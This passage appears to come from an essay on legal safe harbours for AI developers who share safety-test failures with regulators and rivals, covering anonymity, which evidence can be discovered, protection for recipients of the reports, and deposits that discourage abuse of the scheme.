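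AI developers would probably need stronger protection than pilots get. NASA's system mainly protects people from the regulator, but an AI developer could also be sued by victims, customers and investors. Kolt and colleagues also note that anonymity could fail, because readers might identify a developer from the tests it ran. They suggest removing names from the reports that other developers and outside experts receive, but letting trusted government bodies see who sent them.

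A safe harbour could hide wrongdoing. A developer might discover a serious fault, report it to the protected body, leave it unrepaired, and then tell a court that the evidence is confidential. One solution, drawn from the medical law, is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. For a failed virology test, claimants could still get the original scores and transcripts, and question employees about when they learned of the result. They couldn't get the analysis the developer wrote for its rivals, or the rivals' replies.

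Suppose a fault gives a developer a 5% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, and sending rivals a frank analysis of the fault raises the chance to 8%. Sharing then adds $3 million to the developer's expected costs. If the law protects the analysis, sharing no longer adds that $3 million, so the developer has no legal reason to avoid sharing. It still faces an expected loss of $5 million from the fault itself, which gives it a reason to fix the fault.

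The law would also have to cover rivals that receive the report. A rival's lawyers may refuse to accept such reports if claimants can use them to prove that it knew about the danger. If claimants can never use them, the rival can ignore the warning without adding to its legal risk. One compromise would be to protect recipients for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while they test their own models and repair any faults. After that, a court could ask why a rival had done nothing.

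Other conditions could discourage abuse. Kolt and colleagues propose legal penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A developer that used the scheme to hide a fault could lose both its deposit and its protection.

Protecting reports in this way wouldn't help much when a developer is afraid to run the test, because opponents could still obtain the original results. Protecting those results too would encourage testing, but it would also deprive injured people of evidence they need. A duty to test would work better, because the developer would then risk paying for the harm whether or not it had looked for the danger.
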